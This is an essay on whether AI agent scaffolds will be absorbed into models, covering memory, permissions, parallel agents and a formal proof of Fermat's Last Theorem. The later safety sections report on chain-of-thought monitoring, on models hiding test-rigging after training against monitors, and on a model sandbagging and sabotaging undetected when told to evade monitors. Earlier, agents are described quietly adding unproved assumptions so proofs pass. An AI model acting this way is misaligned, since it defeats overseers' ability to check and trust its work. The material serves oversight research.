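Running actions stays outside the model however good its weights become, because a model only writes text and other code has to carry out its commands, as in the eight-line loop. A company can run that loop on its own servers, so that its customers send one request and never see a scaffold, but the loop is still separate from the model.

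It is harder to say whether memory will stay outside the model, because context windows can grow. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) asked students to imagine a window of a trillion tokens, as a simplifying assumption for a different argument. The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens in total, which would fit into such a window more than 160 times. An agent that could use all of that window well would have little need for compaction.

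A model with a larger context window would still need outside storage for anything that has to outlast the run or that other agents can change. An agent's context records what was true when the agent read it. A few minutes after the Fermat proof was complete, one agent was still working from an earlier reading in which the last step was open. It didn't learn that the step was finished until it queried Prove2Me again. A larger window would not have helped, because it would have held the same outdated reading.

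Long projects currently need both kinds of help. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a Tsinghua University system that has formalised four theorems on the way to the same classification. Its longest run lasted 9.17 days, and it compressed its context hundreds of times while maintaining the proof. It also kept an external "proof map" of successful results and failed approaches so that agents wouldn't repeat mistakes. Larger context windows could make most of the compression unnecessary, but agents would still need some shared version of the map.

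### Permissions and independent checks

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $50 without approval. The agent can't learn this rule in general training, because other companies have different rules, so somebody has to supply it. If the agent also holds the password to the company's account, the limit works only while the agent respects it. Training can make the agent more likely to respect the limit, but can't guarantee it. If separate code holds the password and refuses larger payments that haven't been approved, the limit works whatever the agent does.

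Better models can change how strict the rules need to be. Claude Code, for example, replaced human approval of every change with permission rules (McAteer, 2026, *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*). A person now decides once about a whole class of actions instead of being asked each time. That saves a great deal of attention, but code still enforces the rules. The case for keeping permissions outside the model depends on what limits are for, and benchmark scores aren't direct evidence for or against it. A company that trusted its agent completely could choose to do without limits.

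The evidence on checking is more concrete. In the Fermat project, agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. But the reviewers made mistakes. On the last day, one admitted that it had approved a false lemma, after another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. Later that day, a reviewer found that it had approved another false statement because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

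All these agents were Claude, and a model's review of its own work is useful but fallible. Lean applies the same fixed rules to every proof, however convincing the argument sounds. But Prove2Me checked each proof separately and took the statements that proof relied on as given. When the last proof passed, an agent told the project's readers that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic's team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single project. Two outside programs also checked the result, including a separate implementation of Lean's core. The model had learned to ask for an independent check, but it couldn't provide one by approving its own work.

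A proof checker can't check whether a proof establishes the intended statement. Early in the Axiom project, agents often proved a theorem after quietly adding an unproved assumption. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on such results. Better models should make this mistake less often, and reviewing agents can catch some of it, but someone still has to specify the intended statement in advance. For Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the outside programs compared the final statement with a reference version to confirm that they matched.

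### Why one chain isn't enough

The case for using external code to run work in parallel is that it saves time. Brown describes a chain of thought as "inherently serial", because each token depends on the ones before it. He argues that as models think for longer, the wait eventually becomes the bottleneck. Parallel methods, such as taking a majority vote among many answers, finish sooner but use computation less efficiently.

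Suppose a task consists of ten independent subtasks that each take an hour. One chain needs ten hours. Ten sub-agents can work on them at once, and if dividing the task and combining the results takes ten minutes, the whole job takes an hour and ten minutes. More generally, the time with k sub-agents is about

time = S + P/k + C

where S is the work that has to happen in order, P is the work that can be divided into equal shares, and C is the time spent on coordination. If two of the ten hours had to come after everything else, the job would take 2 + 0.8 + 0.17 hours, or nearly three. If every subtask needed the result of the one before, extra agents wouldn't save any time. Unequal subtasks also reduce the benefit, since the job can't finish before the longest one does.

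A faster model shortens the wait without removing the advantage of parallel work. If everything ran ten times as fast, one chain would need an hour and the ten sub-agents seven minutes, the same ratio of about 8.6 to 1. For many users, an hour would be short enough, so faster models could make parallel work unnecessary for today's tasks. People would probably then give the models longer tasks.

At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a single chain would take about 694 days to write the Fermat project's six billion tokens. Finishing in 11 days would take about 63 such chains writing continuously, which fits Anthropic's description of "dozens" of agents. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of parallel work, because a single chain would have repeated itself less. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files duplicate one in another file word for word, and agents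 declared one basic lemma in more than 300 files. But even if half the tokens were unnecessary, a single chain would have needed almost a year.

The Tsinghua team measured a smaller gain from parallel work. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks in parallel, computed shared prerequisites once, and made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. It was 4.2 times as fast as it was without parallel work. The proof network for its last theorem had 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies was 458 levels deep. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, unlimited agents could go at most 66 times as fast as one. The measured gain was far below that, so dependencies between statements probably weren't what limited it.

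Brown's lecture also lists how long successive systems could work on a problem. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and its model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. The list ends with "Today, scaffolds operate over days/weeks". The first three systems are models, and one might expect the fourth to be a model too, because Brown had said in 2025 that the ideal harness is no harness.

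The two positions don't contradict each other, because the 2025 statement was a forecast and the 2026 one describes the present. Brown also closed the lecture with Sutton's bitter lesson, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the long run. In the abstract of another 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he names scaffolds alongside longer chains of thought and multi-agent methods as ways to get better performance from more computation. He had already discussed large groups of agents in his 2025 interview with Latent Space. He objected then mainly to code that makes up for weak reasoning, and code that starts 63 chains at once has a different purpose.

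Still, the lecture makes the slogan hard to take literally. If one chain of thought is too slow for the longest tasks, code outside it has to start other chains and collect their results. A model can decide how to divide the work, and the code may be very short, but a better chain of thought doesn't remove the need for that code.

### When do extra agents help?

Parallel agents save time only if the task can be divided, and they may give worse answers even then. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and reviews the work, a decentralised team debates as equals, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between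 agents.

The study covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, 180 of them on the first four benchmarks below. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total step limit, so each team member had fewer steps. Scores are averages across models, and changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
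|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |

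The financial tasks divide naturally among agents. One can study news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and, with a limited number of steps, covers each less thoroughly. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences, such as looking up the recipe for a stone wall, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a job one agent could have finished in three turns.

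Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. There is a plausible reason for such a threshold, since an agent that already succeeds leaves less for others to add while coordination costs as much as before.

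The 45% threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Some results in the table also don't fit the threshold. The best team outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though single agents scored well above 45%. Centralised teams did much worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, even though single agents scored below 45% there. The structure of the task seems to be a better guide than the threshold to whether a team will help.

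The study tested models from 2025, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold holds, improving models will cross it on more and more tasks, and using teams to improve accuracy will stop being worthwhile. But the study held computation fixed and scored only success, so a team that matched a single agent's success rate in a tenth of the time would have scored no higher. The results are evidence against splitting up short tasks to get better answers, but they don't test Brown's argument, which is about tasks too long for one chain to finish in reasonable time.

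A long proof is more like the Minecraft tasks than the financial ones, since each theorem depends on earlier theorems. Prove2Me made the work divisible among agents by separating statements from proofs. Once the agents had agreed on the statement of a lemma, one could prove it while another used it to prove something else. This works only if the statement is true, which is why the agents spent so much effort reviewing statements first. Whether a task divides well therefore depends partly on the software around the agents.

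### Would the remaining scaffold serve people?

Some practitioners, including Brown, expect nearly all of this code to disappear. McAteer forecasts that models will keep absorbing parts of the harness and engineers will keep deleting those parts. He thinks the remaining code will be "a harness for human attention rather than for the model", meaning that it will mainly help people follow what agents are doing and decide when to step in.

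McAteer bases this on a history of what scaffolds required of models and what models could do. AutoGPT required far more than the models of 2023 could manage. Coding assistants then required less, with a person in charge of the loop. In February 2025, Claude Code put the model back in charge of the loop, at about the time models became reliable enough to run it. This is a sensible reading of events, but it relies on McAteer's own judgement of both the requirements and the models' abilities, and the same history fits the view that models and scaffolds improve together. He argues for that view himself when he explains why agents improved so much around Christmas 2025. He quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, who found the cause hard to identify because the scaffold, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed.

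Experiments support the first half of the forecast for some jobs. Reasoning models now direct their own deliberation, which scaffolds used to do, and *Harness-Zero* trained a small model to keep many of its scaffold's routines when run in a minimal loop. There is no comparable evidence that training can replace tools, shared records or enforced permissions, which McAteer counts as parts of the harness.

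The second half is opinion so far, though the mathematical projects show early signs of it. Axiom's project page shows people which agents are working and what they have just verified, and FormaTheoria stops and hands doubtful cases to a person. But the software that Anthropic credits with rescuing the Fermat project organised work for the agents. The few people involved could probably have followed progress with much less software.

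Models may also take over some of the work of managing people's attention. On the night the Fermat proof was completed, a team member asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalised. One of the agents decided to send a single jargon-free reply of at most six lines, explaining what had been checked and what still needed checking.

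## What does the answer change for safety and evaluation?

People can see more of an agent's planning when a scaffold does it than when a trained model does. In 2023 several researchers preferred scaffolds for that reason, apart from their performance benefits. Whether the planning is done by a scaffold or a model also affects how much people can learn from a safety test, because anyone with access to a model can put it in a better scaffold after the test.

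### The case for agents that people can read

Cotton-Barratt asked where an agent's pursuit of goals comes from, since a model that only predicts text isn't much of an agent. He saw three possible sources. The model could be imitating an agent from its training text, or training could have selected for goal-directed behaviour because it succeeds. The third possibility is that a scaffold could give the model a goal, request a plan and turn each part of the plan into a new prompt.

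Training worried him most, because developers might not understand the goals they had selected for. A scaffolded agent's goals would be written in its prompts, where people could read and change them. Its plans and criticisms would also be ordinary text, and software could help people check the huge volume of it. The forward passes that produced the text would remain opaque, but he thought they might be much less agent-like than the whole system.

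The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that year that language model agents are a particularly safe route to general AI, partly because such agents keep their beliefs and plans in natural language. Christiano thought that, at any given level of ability, an agent is safer the more it relies on scaffolding and the less on a larger model. He thought people could oversee such an agent more easily, and that it would be less likely to hide other aims by behaving well in training.

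Christiano accepted some reinforcement learning, but he wanted an overseer to judge each action and reward it without regard to its actual results. For example, rewarding an agent for raising a company's profits would favour fraud that works, whereas under Christiano's approach the agent would gain nothing from fraud unless the overseer approved of the plan. One participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent could still learn to exploit an overseer's mistakes.

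Habryka replied that developers wouldn't build agents this way. He expected them to use end-to-end training, which he considered one of the worst ways for AI to develop because the results would be hard to audit. So he and Christiano disagreed more about what developers would do than about what would be safe.

Cotton-Barratt also thought that combining the two approaches would make the readable text around an agent less trustworthy, because an agent whose goals come from training may have a reason to misrepresent its thoughts. He had a similar worry about scaffolds produced by a long automated search on one fixed set of tasks, since their parts might learn to pursue those tasks in ways their messages don't show. Several of the 2026 searches were of this kind, although they produced readable code and text.

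### Can people trust the reasoning of trained agents?

Developers trained agents on results, as Habryka expected, but the agents still do most of their hard reasoning in text. Cotton-Barratt warned about this combination, in which people can read an agent's plans but training selected the behaviour behind them.

Early evidence on monitoring models' reasoning was encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second language model read the chain of thought of a reasoning model working on programming tasks. The monitor could catch far more cheating when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, even if it was weaker than the model it monitored.

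The second half of that title refers to what can happen when developers train against the monitor. Suppose a model can earn its reward by rigging the tests, and developers remove the reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to do so. Under GRPO, attempts in which the model writes down the plan get a negative weight, but those in which it rigs the tests without mentioning it still get a positive one. Training can therefore teach the model to hide cheating as well as to avoid it.

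In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. They also asked for reporting, which under the EU's code of practice becomes a filing to the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

Reassuringly, models were bad at controlling what they wrote while reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether models can follow instructions about how to write their chain of thought. No leading model that OpenAI tested scored above 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instructions but kept breaking them. A model that can't follow such instructions would probably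 also struggle to hide a plan from a monitor.

That reassurance lasted about six months. Forkast, a news site, reports controllability scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra also does some latent reasoning through a looped design called recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) reported that this saves computation but leaves part of the reasoning unwritten.

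OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

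Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, suggest that this limit rules out less than it used to. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, AISI found that, without writing any working, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Mathematics may be a poor guide to how well a model can plan sabotage without writing the plan down. But Cotton-Barratt's argument relied on each unwritten step being small, and these steps are growing.

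AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The models were also explicitly instructed to do so in this test, and AISI gave no figures on how often models leave content out in normal use. The AISI report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

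A model can become harder to monitor and better behaved at the same time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be. But if the flags depended partly on incriminating text, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less of it.

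*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) says monitoring depends on five conditions, and a failure in any one can break it. Astra has weakened the condition that complex reasoning must require a written chain of thought. Outsiders also may not be able to see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the full text. Whoever ran the scaffold in Cotton-Barratt's design would have had access to all of the agent's plans, but with OpenAI's models only OpenAI does.

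Scaffolds still record every command, file and message between sub-agents. That record shows what an agent did even when its written reasoning is misleading. But the results from Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitor with only this record would miss a lot.

### What does a safety test measure?

A benchmark score belongs to the model and scaffold together, which matters more for safety tests than for most comparisons. A company choosing a model mainly needs to know which one is better. A safety tester needs to know whether anyone could get the model to do something dangerous. If b is what a user can spend on a task, the relevant quantity is

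D(m, b) = the highest A(m, s) over all scaffolds s that cost at most b to run

A test in one scaffold gives a lower bound on D. A low score may mean the model lacks the ability or only that the tester's scaffold failed to bring it out.

The gap can be large. In a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Starace also cites an evaluation of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing scaffolds made exact scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. Rankings are therefore more reliable than claims that a model can't do something.

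Scaffolds may matter less in tests of how a model behaves than in tests of what it can do. In another study that Starace cites, with 62,808 evaluations of six models, the scaffold had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

Brown criticised safety tests mainly for their small budgets. In the 2026 lecture, he said that tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons typically cost less than $100 in computation, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. He proposed plotting performance against computation and projecting the curve to budgets that testers can't afford. High-budget tests can also give early warning, because something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

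AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures part of such a curve. It uses a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

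The token budget even affected how fast models appeared to be progressing. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra computation. Earlier models often plateaued early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. AISI dates the change in cybersecurity to November 2025.

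A large compute budget helps little without a scaffold that can use it, because a minimal loop has to stop when its context window is full. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) combined larger budgets with compaction and repeated attempts. It recommends that evaluators report these choices and compare models at matched budgets over a wide range.

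Projecting the curve as far as Brown suggests would be risky. In AISI's figures, 20 times the tokens gave 7 times the horizon. If that relationship held across Brown's factor of 100,000, a 2-hour horizon would become about 3,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Two data points can't support such a forecast. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation helped most where agents could check their own work. Brown noted that the only sure way to learn what an agent does after a month is to run it for that long.

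Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some models now keep improving when given more computation on a task than they ever used on one in training. Developers therefore can't assume that they saw a model's best work during training. He expects better context management and multi-agent methods to extend these gains, and scaffolds supply much of both.

Some developers already accept the principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to test with multi-agent setups, optimised prompts and useful tools, and to extrapolate to the resources a real attacker would have. The reviewers wanted the company to specify those resources. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and they often share a connection that has strict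 usage limits. They may be unable to find a good scaffold, let alone run it on a large budget.

### Can abilities jump after release?

If a scaffold can add a great deal, a model may become more capable after release without any retraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the size of such gains from published results. They asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement:

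compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that matches the improved score without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, search and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much computation, so the gain, C′/C, was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

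Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they studied were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. A tree-searching agent's gain on HumanEval was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase, but the agent used about 80 times as much computation per problem. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also tended to be specific to one kind of task, while more training usually helps with tasks of all kinds.

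A newer estimate suggests that much of the agent's gain could have come from computation alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much when it runs to perform equally well. At that rate, using 80 times the computation per problem is worth about 23 times the training computation. The rate varies between tasks and comes from other models, so this is only a rough check.

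The 2023 figures are also a poor guide to today's models because developers now build in many of those enhancements before release. A reasoning model already works step by step and has often been trained to use tools, so adding these later won't produce gains its developer didn't expect. Large gains remain possible when the usual setup leaves out something the model could use, as it did with memory in ARC-AGI-3. They are less likely to come from a new scaffold in coding.

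Cybersecurity is a worrying case because attackers can improve their agents themselves. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives attackers clear feedback for refining an agent or trying again. They therefore have the reliable checker that makes scaffolds work well, and ransomware profits can pay for the computation.

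Christiano warned that such jumps could be larger if developers underinvest in agents. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents now would slow later progress by half a day, because the easy improvements would already have been made. A critic answered that better scaffolds built now would also be ready for stronger models when they arrive. Christiano did not favour deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety, but he wanted evaluators to publish what agents could do so that fewer people would be surprised.

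Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level in tests. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its time horizon on cyberattacks reaches 8 hours, but tests it with only 2.5 million tokens per task. If a larger token budget could multiply the horizon by 7, as in AISI's results, protections should begin when the measured horizon reaches about 1.1 hours. The buffer would have to be larger to allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet, and no current measurement shows how much larger.
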